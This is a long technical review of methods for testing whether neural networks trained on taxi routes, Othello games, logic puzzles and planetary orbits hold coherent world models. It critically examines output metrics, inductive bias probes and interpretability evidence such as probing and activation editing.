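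### Drawing the map implied by the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes, using routes generated between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their procedure keeps every intersection in its true place and draws the real streets wherever a route is legal. When a route takes an illegal turn, the procedure adds a false street labelled with that turn's direction and chooses the end point that makes the largest number of later turns legal. It allows only one street in each direction from an intersection, and it limits the length of false streets and the number of streets at each intersection.

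For the network trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. With the strictest limits, the procedure could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes into the map. The maps were also incoherent with looser limits, and with routes between the kinds of places used in training.

To test whether a network with a correct map could produce a similarly inaccurate one through a few copying mistakes, Vafa and colleagues took legal routes and changed the direction of one random turn in some of them, so that as many routes contained an error as in the network's output. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes.

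This control rules out isolated mistakes as the cause of the strange map, but the network could still have a correct map and lose track of its position on it. In the control, the route after a changed turn still follows the real streets from the right corner, so the procedure can account for the change with a short false street. A network that has lost track of its position may continue with turns that are legal only from some other corner, and the procedure then adds false streets to fit them. The strange map is therefore good evidence that the network's outputs do not fit one street plan, but weaker evidence that the network contains a strange map.

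### Detours

To test whether the inconsistency matters in use, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's predicted turn with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The replacement was either random or "adversarial", meaning the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid.

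| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
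| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 0.99<sup>38</sup>, or 68 per cent, of rides have no detour. Vafa and colleagues found that 66 per cent of rides stayed valid under adversarial detours, so the shortest-paths network probably failed on nearly every ride with a detour.

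"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" attributes the networks' fragility under detours to their faulty models, and notes that the network with the best scores also handled detours best. But a network trained only on shortest routes has no wrong turns in its training data, so every detour is also out of distribution. A network with separate heuristics for efficient driving would fail in the same way.

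Later results suggest that the compression score poorly predicts how well a network handles detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on the random walks and replaced 75 per cent of the networks' turns with random detours. A network trained to predict several tokens jointly scored 0.32 on compression, against 0.65 for one with ordinary next-token training, but it completed 87 per cent of its rides and the other completed 85 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues compared a large and a small random-walks network with compression scores of 0.524 and 0.523. Under adversarial detours, the large network completed 63 per cent of its rides and the small one 78 per cent.

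The 0.65 also suggests that more training could have improved Vafa and colleagues' networks. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walks network on each route once, while Teoh and colleagues made six passes through the data because performance had not levelled off after one. The two scores are not directly comparable, though, because Teoh and colleagues also used a narrower network with the same number of layers and tested only journeys that need at most 50 turns, which makes the test easier.

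### Othello

Two existing Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, show a similar contrast. Both did well when researchers checked whether their next moves were legal and whether a probe could recover the board, but Vafa and colleagues' metrics clearly separated them.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
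|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

In both Othello and Manhattan, the networks trained on more varied sequences did better. Variety probably matters more than quantity, since training on noisy shortest paths brought no clear improvement over training on plain ones, even with ten times as many paths. Someone who needs a system with a correct model may therefore want training data that include bad moves and roundabout routes, even if the system should never produce them.

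The compression test was harder for the championship network because Vafa and colleagues took the boards from random games, which look quite unlike tournament play. The low scores show that the network is inconsistent on such boards, but they do not measure how consistent it is on boards that strong players reach.

### How the threshold changes the result

The choice of the threshold ε can change a score from very poor to nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with several thresholds on smaller samples.

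| Threshold ε | Random walks: compression | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts almost everything, so it scores like the ring, with high compression and low recall. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no network recovers the true model at any threshold, but the size of the problem varies a good deal. At 0.0001, the random-walks network scores 0.79 and 0.97, which is much better than 0.50. Testers should report both scores over a range of thresholds, because either one alone can be made to look good.

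Any threshold also counts unlikely outputs as illegal. If a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the pair of histories fails the test at ε = 0.01, although the network's predictions hardly differ. A network trained on good moves may also give a legal but foolish move a probability below ε because players rarely make it.

With noisy shortest paths, even a perfect predictor could fail the test. A driver's route so far gives clues about where the simulated traffic is, so the likely next turns may differ between two routes that end at the same corner. The automaton's states omit this information because traffic doesn't affect which turns are legal. Before running the test, researchers should therefore check whether the history contains useful information that the states omit. If it does, asking the system directly which moves are legal, when it can answer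 such questions, is better than inferring this from its predictions.

### Logic puzzles and newer language models

Vafa and colleagues used seating puzzles to test directly whether the outputs of eight language models fit one consistent model. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of them. To test compression, which means treating the same state the same way however it was reached, they gave a model two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, then asked about five further statements after each.

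GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Across the eight models, accuracy on the puzzles ranged from 77 to 100 per cent, compression from 0.08 to 0.53, and recall from 0.18 to 0.57. The table gives the top compression score, 0.53, to Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. This conflicts with the paper's text, which says that no model exceeded 40 per cent and elsewhere gives the maximum as 0.35. The other seven models scored 0.35 or less.

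Ordinary mistakes could explain much of this. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Its two answers about one statement agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 per cent, and its answers agree on all five statements 21 per cent of the time. This equals GPT-4's score, so a model could get that score without any false belief about seating. To detect a false belief, the tester would have to ask the same questions several times in different words and see whether the same errors recur.

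These results are for models from 2024 or earlier and should not be used to judge current ones. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the puzzle test on newer models. *From Word to World* (2025) tests some newer models on a related task, predicting the next state of a text-based environment. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples raised its accuracy in a simulated science environment from 57 to 73 per cent. This score measures the accuracy of single predictions and does not show whether predictions after different histories are consistent.

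### What a poor score shows

A poor compression score shows that the system responds differently to histories that it should treat alike. This is useful to know even when the cause is unknown, because a user who reaches the same situation in two ways may get incompatible answers.

The score does not show which part of the system is at fault. A system with no model may be following habits that depend on the exact sequence of moves, like the two-step rule. One with a wrong model may keep two copies of the same place and connect them to different streets. Or the system may have a correct model but misjudge its position on it. Comparing the scores narrows this down a little. High compression with low recall suggests that the system treats different states as one, as the ring does. Low compression with high recall, which the random-walks network has, suggests that the system can usually tell different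 states apart but doesn't do so reliably.

A system can fail the compression test even if it correctly represents two histories as leading to the same place, because the inconsistency may arise much later, during the continuation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories in the random-walks network. At the end of both histories, the network's internal activity encoded the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

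They then kept 60 pairs of twelve-turn histories fixed and changed only the destination. When the destination was one to four turns away, the compression score was 0.983. When it was more than 60 turns away, the score fell to 0.167 and illegal turns were about 150 times as frequent. Since the histories had not changed, the drop must come from the new destinations and the longer journeys to them. Other testers can run this check without looking inside the system. If the score is high for short continuations and falls steadily as they get longer, the system may be losing track along the way. If the score is low even for short continuations, the system is more likely mishandling the two histories.

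### When there is no automaton

Nobody can write an automaton for medicine or office work. Vafa and colleagues suspect that compression and distinction would extend to richer domains, but leave this to future work. Part of the method is easy to apply in such domains because it requires knowledge only of particular pairs of histories, not of every state.

To test compression, the tester only needs to know that two histories should lead to the same situation. For example, two patient records may contain the same facts in a different order, or two series of bank transfers may leave every account with the same balance. The tester asks the same follow-up questions after both histories and counts how often the answers differ. To test distinction, the tester needs two histories that lead to different situations and at least one question whose correct answer differs between them. An expert can often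 supply such a question without being able to list all the rules.

The results are harder to interpret without a full list of states, because the tester cannot sample them evenly and the score describes only the pairs the expert thought of. The expert may also be wrong that two histories are equivalent. If the order of events in a patient record matters medically, a system that gives different answers may be right, so it is worth having a second expert check the failed pairs before counting them as errors. Repeating each question after the *same* history shows how many disagreements occur by chance. Only disagreements beyond that number are evidence that the system treats the two histories differently.

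## Testing how the system extrapolates to new tasks

The compression and distinction tests examine a system on its original task. Developers also train existing systems on new tasks, which should be easier to learn if the system has a good model of the domain. An *inductive bias probe* tests whether the system uses such a model when it learns new tasks. The tester trains copies of the system on many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then checks which inputs the copies treat alike.

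*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the probe. A few examples never determine the answers for all other inputs, so any learner has to extrapolate. Its *inductive bias* is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. Suppose a learner is told that the walk LLR has the label 1 and must then label RLL. On the five-position line with the start at 3, both walks end at position 2, so a learner that goes by position answers 1. A learner that goes by the last step has no reason to, because LLR ends with R and RLL ends with L.

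### The two scores

For each small task, the tester randomly labels every position 0 or 1, then gives some walks the label of the position where they end. The tester trains a fresh copy of the system on these walks and asks it to label others. The table shows an invented system's answers on four such tasks for the walks LLR, RLL, LR and RL. LR and RL both end at position 3.

| Task | Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | LLR | RLL | LR | RL |
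|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let φ(*x*) be the state that input *x* leads to, and *m<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) the system's answer after training on task *t*. The score for *respecting state* is

R-IB = probability that *m<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) = *m<sub>t</sub>*(*x'*), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x'*),

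and the score for *distinguishing state* is

D-IB = 1 − probability that *m<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) = *m<sub>t</sub>*(*x'*), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x'*).

LLR and RLL get the same answer on three of the four tasks, and LR and RL on two, so R-IB is 5/8, or 0.625. Four pairs of walks end at different positions, which makes 16 comparisons. The answers differ in 6 of them, so D-IB is 6/16, or 0.375.

A system that always labelled walks by position would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because two positions get the same random label half the time. One can rescale the scores so that this system gets 1 on both. If random guessing scores 0 on the new R-IB scale, the invented system's 0.625 becomes 0.25. If giving every walk the same answer scores 0 on the new D-IB scale, its 0.375 becomes 0.75. Vafa and colleagues report D-IB scores of up to 0.99, so they must have rescaled too. Their two descriptions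 of the scale contradict each other, but their comparisons make sense only if higher scores are better.

As with compression and distinction, a tester needs both scores. After rescaling, a system that gives every walk the same answer gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random gets a perfect D-IB. Neither score measures accuracy, so both would stay the same if the invented system swapped every 0 and 1 in its answers.

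### What the tester has to choose

The compression test requires the tester to define the states first, and its results also depend on the choice of inputs. In random Othello games, two sequences rarely lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A system that only recognised reordered moves would therefore seem to track the board state. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that reach one common board through the same ten moves in different orders, and tested the networks on the partial sequences within them.

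The number of examples in each task has a large effect on the scores. When Vafa and colleagues raised this number from 10 to 500 for an Othello transformer, R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The number of training steps mattered much less for this network. Scores are therefore comparable only between systems tested with the same settings.

If the outputs are numbers rather than labels, the tester also has to decide which functions of the state make reasonable tasks and how to measure how similar two answers are. Vafa and colleagues compare the system with an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state. When the oracle gives similar answers for two inputs, the system should too.

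When testers cannot train a system further, they can put labelled examples in a prompt. Vafa and colleagues tried this with three reasoning models from 2025. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. The trial was small and gives little evidence about later models.

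### Predicting orbits without predicting forces

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Between a planet of mass *m*<sub>1</sub> and a star of mass *m*<sub>2</sub> at a distance *r*, the force is

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also acquires something like Newton's model. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence gave the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals.

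The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² (the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating a planet's last position would give an *R*² of at least 0.998, so comparing errors is more informative. The network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

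In Newton's model, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small tasks, each a simple function of this state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict force. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then applied *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. This produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. The task was feasible, because an oracle given the true states led to the correct law every time. Vafa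 and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

The five formulas are weak evidence for five laws. A single network made all the predictions, and each sample consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the formulas differ because the samples contained different points. If the predictions had followed any simple law, even a false one, the search should have found nearly the same formula each time.

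Two of the formulas look like fits to noise. One is *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). Planets in the simulations had a mass of at most 0.001, so if the formula uses the same units, its value is 0.540 for every planet. The other is *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*<sub>1</sub>)). For a planet of mass 0.00001, changing the mass by 1 per cent takes the sine through about 76 full cycles, so the formula gives almost arbitrary values for nearly identical planets. The regression shows that no simple law describes the predictions. The network may have only heuristics, or it may have a usable model that the further training did not use.

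### Grouping by legal next move

Vafa and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often got some of the discs wrong, yet the reconstructed board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is possible because a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and many discs are not part of any such line at a given moment.

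This suggested that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. To test this, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into one score for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. Across five types of network, the first score ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 and the second from 0.61 to 0.80. For every type, the networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if both boards allowed the same moves.

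They obtained a similar result on a five-position line, where the walker may also stay put. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, and networks distinguished them less well than pairs with different legal moves. But positions with the same legal moves are also closer together, on average 1.3 steps apart compared with 2.3 for the other pairs, so the networks might be confusing neighbours. Comparing positions 2 and 3, which allow the same moves, with positions 1 and 2, which do not, would separate the two explanations, because both pairs are one step apart. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways.

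A system that grouped states only by their legal next moves would soon propose illegal moves. The Othello networks' top choice was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, so they must keep track of more than the current legal moves. The grouping therefore describes what further training uses, which may be only part of what the network represents. The wrong discs are not clear evidence of a wrong model, because a network that has to fill in all 64 squares must put something in each, including those it has no information about.

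On the line, the networks' top choice was always legal, but this shows much less, because a network could do this by always choosing to stay put.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer a different explanation for the planetary result. Vafa and colleagues' network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins instead of receiving it as a number, and gave each bin its own list of 768 initially random numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other.

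Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the published network and recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only about 0.86. The recovered positions for a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network which represents positions so poorly cannot work out distances reliably, let alone forces.

In smaller experiments with a point swinging back and forth on a line, they measured how the error in this internal map depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *N*. It followed

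1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*<sup>1.33</sup>/*N*<sup>1.15</sup>.

Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Progress slowed at larger scales, so adding data alone may not be a practical fix when there are 7,000 bins.

The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors accumulate as the network feeds its own predictions back in, and the predicted planet soon falls into the star or flies off. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the positions in the training input, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best networks with bins.

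The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could see. Predicting the orbit with Newton's laws requires only two positions, which give the planet's location and velocity, but having many helps when fitting an ellipse. They used linear probes to look in each network for the size and components of the force, and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse.

| Positions the network can see | *R*² for the ellipse | *R*² for the force | Long-range predictions |
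|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 | Better |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 | Worse |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-context network fits ellipses, as Kepler did, and the short-context network computes forces, as Newton did. The networks differ in degree, since each also encodes the other's quantities fairly accurately. Without a causal intervention, we also can't tell whether either network uses the quantities the probes found.

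Giving a planet a sudden push would distinguish a network that computes forces from one that fits an ellipse. Two steps after the push, the force-based network, which sees only the last two positions, has only positions from the new orbit. The other network fits its ellipse to the last 100 positions, which still include the old orbit, so its predictions should be wrong. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. It should go wrong around a heavier star, because all their simulations used a star of the same mass and two positions don't reveal how strongly a star pulls, while 100 positions contain enough information to adjust.

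### Whether the ellipse-fitter is wrong

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a network can have a valid world model without knowing Newton's laws, because many models may do equally well on a single task. Liu also notes that fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion, which Newton's laws cover.

A single planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, so a network that represents the ellipse's dimensions correctly but leaves out the force has a limited model of that planet's motion, not a wrong one. The model would be wrong if the network also treated *every* path as an ellipse, including that of a planet pulled by two stars. A tester could check for this by showing the network such a path and seeing whether it keeps predicting an ellipse even as evidence against one accumulates.

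This conclusion applies to Liu and colleagues' own network. Vafa and colleagues' network had a different input format and more varied stars, and nobody has shown that it fits ellipses.

### Whether further training changes what it measures

The inductive bias probe alters the system it tests. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can destroy the knowledge a tester is looking for. They repeated the planetary experiment and compared several ways of obtaining the force on 50 test sets with conditions unlike those in training.

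| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Further training of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Further training changed the deep layers most. In the units that changed most, speed and distance from the star became harder to decode, while mass stayed as easy to decode as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the further training data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could reduce its loss on such narrow data without keeping everything it needed for other stars.

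Narrow data cannot fully explain Vafa and colleagues' result, because their larger force experiment included stars of many masses and still produced no recognisable law. The linear probe also succeeded only partly. Its average error of 25 per cent leaves it far from Newton's law, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from it is 1/*r*² plus a leftover term involving the distance and the star's mass. In the true law, the masses multiply 1/*r*², so a heavier star pulls harder at every distance, whereas the separate 1/*r*² term in the extracted formula is the same whatever the star's mass.

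Liu and colleagues' seemingly low *R*² of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93, slightly above the 0.91 that Internò and colleagues report as a success. Liu and colleagues examined the lists of numbers at the network's input, while Internò and colleagues found that the force became easiest to decode in a deep layer. The network may well start from a poor map and improve it in later layers.

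Testers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a network with knowledge it gained only during the test. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. A linear probe for the explosion's internal energy had an average error of 140 per cent, which correctly reflected this failure. Further training of the whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent, but that figure included what the network learned from the extra training and so did not measure what the original network knew.

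*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) also suggests that poor results after further training don't necessarily mean the system's internal model is wrong. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them. The network never saw coordinates, but a world map appeared in its internal activity. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the network on them with one task at a time. After training on angles, it could use the new cities in all seven tasks, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances.

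When Park trained the network on distances together with a second task, the network tended to store the new cities away from its existing map, even though that map was sound. A linear probe fitted to other cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when the training left out distances. A network that had learned about the same cities from the start placed them correctly, so the cities' location did not cause the error.

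Whether further training uses earlier learning can even depend on how large the network's settings were before any training. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked this out exactly for a very simple kind of network. In their theory, a number *k* sets how readily further training uses a given feature of the input. Suppose the original training gave a feature the weight β, and *c* measures the overall size of the initial settings. If the output layer restarts from zero, *k* is larger for this feature than for one with no weight by a factor of

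[(1 + √(1 + (β/*c*)²))/2]².

With β = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the factor is about 2,550, so further training strongly favours features the network already uses. With *c* = 10, it is 1.005, and the original training makes almost no difference. A probe of the second network would reveal almost nothing about what it had learned. Anguita and colleagues found that in larger networks, the initial settings also affected results after further training, but the formula applies only to the simple kind.

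### Checking the probe against untrained networks

If the probe measures what a system has learned about a domain, an untrained network of the same design should score worse. Vafa and colleagues tested this and found that training raised the transformer's R-IB from 0.27 to 0.48 on the five-position line but did not improve it in Othello.

| Othello transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy at saying which colour has more discs |
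|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

The untrained network scored at least as well on both measures as the network trained on moves, but it was much worse at learning a real new task that depends on the board. Training had clearly taught the other network something useful that the two scores did not reflect.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores learn new Othello tasks better. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and correlate it with performance on three tasks, but don't say whether the correlations are positive or negative. Recalculating them from the published tables shows that a higher ratio went with *lower* accuracy. On one task, which asks whether black has more discs along the edges, the correlation is −0.96. An untrained network of an older design strongly influences these results,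 because its answers were close to random, which gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and a ratio of about 23, while every other network had a ratio below 5. The correlations remain negative without it.

A tester can guard against several of these problems by running an untrained copy of the system through the same procedure and by fitting a linear probe to the system before further training. Comparing the probe's results with those obtained after further training narrows the diagnosis.

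| Linear probe before further training | Answers after further training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The system has the information, and new tasks can use it |
| Good | Poor | The system has the information, but further training ignored or overwrote it |
| Poor | Good | Further training taught the system the answer |
| Poor | Poor | The information is missing, or the system stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read |

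The planetary network seems to belong in the second row. To see whether further training overwrote the information about the force or left it unused, a tester could save copies of the network at intervals and fit the linear probe to each. If the force becomes harder to decode as training proceeds, the information is being overwritten, but if it remains easy to decode while the answers stay poor, the information is going unused.

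## Looking inside the system before blaming its model

A system can fail an output test because its internal model is wrong or because it misreads a correct one. A tester with access to a network's internal activity can often tell which. The tester first decodes the state, checks that the network uses the decoded representation, and checks how the network relates states to one another. The tester then traces a failure to its source and tries to restore performance. Each edit is compared with a control edit of equal size.

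Beckmann and colleagues took all these steps with TaxiGPT in a preprint of September 2026. They focused on the large network trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers at every layer. Vafa and colleagues had concluded from its routes that the network was far from recovering the street map.

### Reading the state

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection its own direction in the network's activity, called its *intersection feature*. To read the taxi's position at a new moment, they picked the intersection whose average activity was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this gave the correct intersection 99.7 per cent of the time on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the reading was correct on at least 90 per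 cent of visits.

A positive probe result shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may not have worked it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about the first experiments on the Othello network, which used nonlinear probes powerful enough that they might have computed the board themselves. Even a linear readout may owe part of its success to the input, as with the walker's position. In TaxiGPT, a linear readout of latitude and longitude from the intersection features had an *R*² of 0.988, but the same readout from an untrained network had about 0.5, so only the difference is evidence of learning.

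A negative result may only mean that the tester looked for the wrong quantity. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20 per cent, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. When later researchers instead tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, linear probes were more than 99 per cent accurate. To see why, let *m* be +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can compute that product.

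### Checking that the network uses it

A perfectly accurate probe can still fail to identify what the network uses. Suppose the activity contains two numbers, *z*<sub>1</sub> = *p* + *n* and *z*<sub>2</sub> = *n*, where *p* is the position and *n* is an irrelevant fluctuation. Later layers read only *z*<sub>1</sub>. The best probe computes *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>, which equals *p* exactly. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.5 to *z*<sub>1</sub> and subtracts 0.5 from *z*<sub>2</sub>, so later layers receive only half of the intended change. A tester who compares average activity at neighbouring positions finds a difference of 1 in *z*<sub>1</sub> and none in *z*<sub>2</sub>. Reading the position along this direction is noisier because *z*<sub>1</sub> includes *n*, but adding the difference to the activity gives later layers the full change.

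Something like this may happen in the TaxiGPT network trained on shortest paths. A linear probe read the position correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for the method based on averages. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the same directions to change the position, the averages worked better, succeeding in 35.5 per cent of cases compared with 20.5 per cent for the probe.

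In their position-editing test, the taxi stands at an intersection X, one move from its destination. Another intersection, T, is also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. At layer 11, the researchers subtract the feature of X and add that of T, then check whether the network chooses the turn that would reach the destination from T. The random-walks network did so in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time with the features of random intersections.

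The 93 per cent is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes. But across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit still worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of intersections. The edit also gave the network more than a list of the legal turns at T. Manhattan's intersections have about two exits on average, so with only that list the network should have picked the right turn roughly half the time.

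Edits can also rule out memorised sequences as an explanation. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that the Othello experiments included edits towards boards that ordinary play cannot produce. The network had never seen a game lead to such a board, yet it predicted legal moves for it.

If an edit fails, the representation may still be in use. The tester may have chosen the wrong layer. In TaxiGPT, the best layer for reading the position (18) was not the best for changing it (11). The network may also keep several copies. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that in the original Othello experiments, editing one layer had some effect but editing several worked better. TaxiGPT keeps copies at earlier tokens, since it computes its position partly from its records of previous positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased these records on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of the position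 reading fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing an equal number of random dimensions had no effect.

### Checking the relations between states

Many researchers who study the inside of networks would say that TaxiGPT has a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), their working definition of a world model is an internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. But a network with the ring model can also meet that definition, so finding a false link requires testing which state the network predicts after each action.

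The intersection features show which turns are legal at 99.4 per cent of intersections, but this result covers only the exits, not where they lead. Beckmann and colleagues therefore ran two tests of the streets themselves.

In the *steering test*, they inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged ride, gave the network a legal turn, and recorded which intersection feature grew most. Out of more than 4,500 candidates, the correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. In the *probing test*, they fitted one linear probe for each compass direction to predict, from ordinary rides, the feature of the intersection a turn would reach. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of the fitting.

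In the probing test, some of the knowledge may come from the probe rather than the network. Since the features also encode location, a probe might learn roughly how far "north" shifts the taxi and use that to find the next intersection, without reading a stored street. The steering test avoids this problem because the network itself produces the next intersection, but it puts the network in a very artificial situation. While a smaller network was training, its top-five steering score fell from 59.3 to 32.2 per cent as its probing score rose from 72.4 to 82.6. The researchers therefore treat a high steering score as evidence that the network encodes the streets, but don't treat a low score as evidence against this.

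Neither percentage shows whether the remaining errors are false streets. If they were, both tests should give the same wrong intersection for the same street, and the network's routes should sometimes depend on that wrong intersection. Someone who suspects that the network's map is wrong would learn more from a list of such streets than from a higher overall score.

### Tracing a failure to its source

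A network with an accurate map may still miss the destination, because it also has to choose among the legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found what they call a *goal compass*, a plane in the network's activity in which the angle encodes the direction of the destination. They could read this direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi drove that way. When they removed it, the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent, while more than 99 per cent of moves stayed legal. Removing a random plane made almost no difference. A missed destination is therefore not enough to show that the map is wrong, because the fault may be in the compass.

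Illegal turns need another explanation. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of trips of the kind Vafa and colleagues used to draw their strange map, even though its position could still be decoded 99 per cent of the time. The explanation starts with how the network stores intersections. It has more than 4,500 intersection features, but 90 per cent of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions, so many features partly overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

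Let *w* be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, *c* the overlap between its feature and a wrong one (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), and *e* the stray activity in the wrong one's direction. The reading for the wrong intersection is *wc* + *e*, so it overtakes the true one when

*e* > *w*(1 − *c*).

The average *c* for an intersection's nearest neighbour among the features is 0.668. The stray activity has to exceed 169 when *w* is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals. It only has to exceed 81 when *w* is 244, which is typical of one group of failures.

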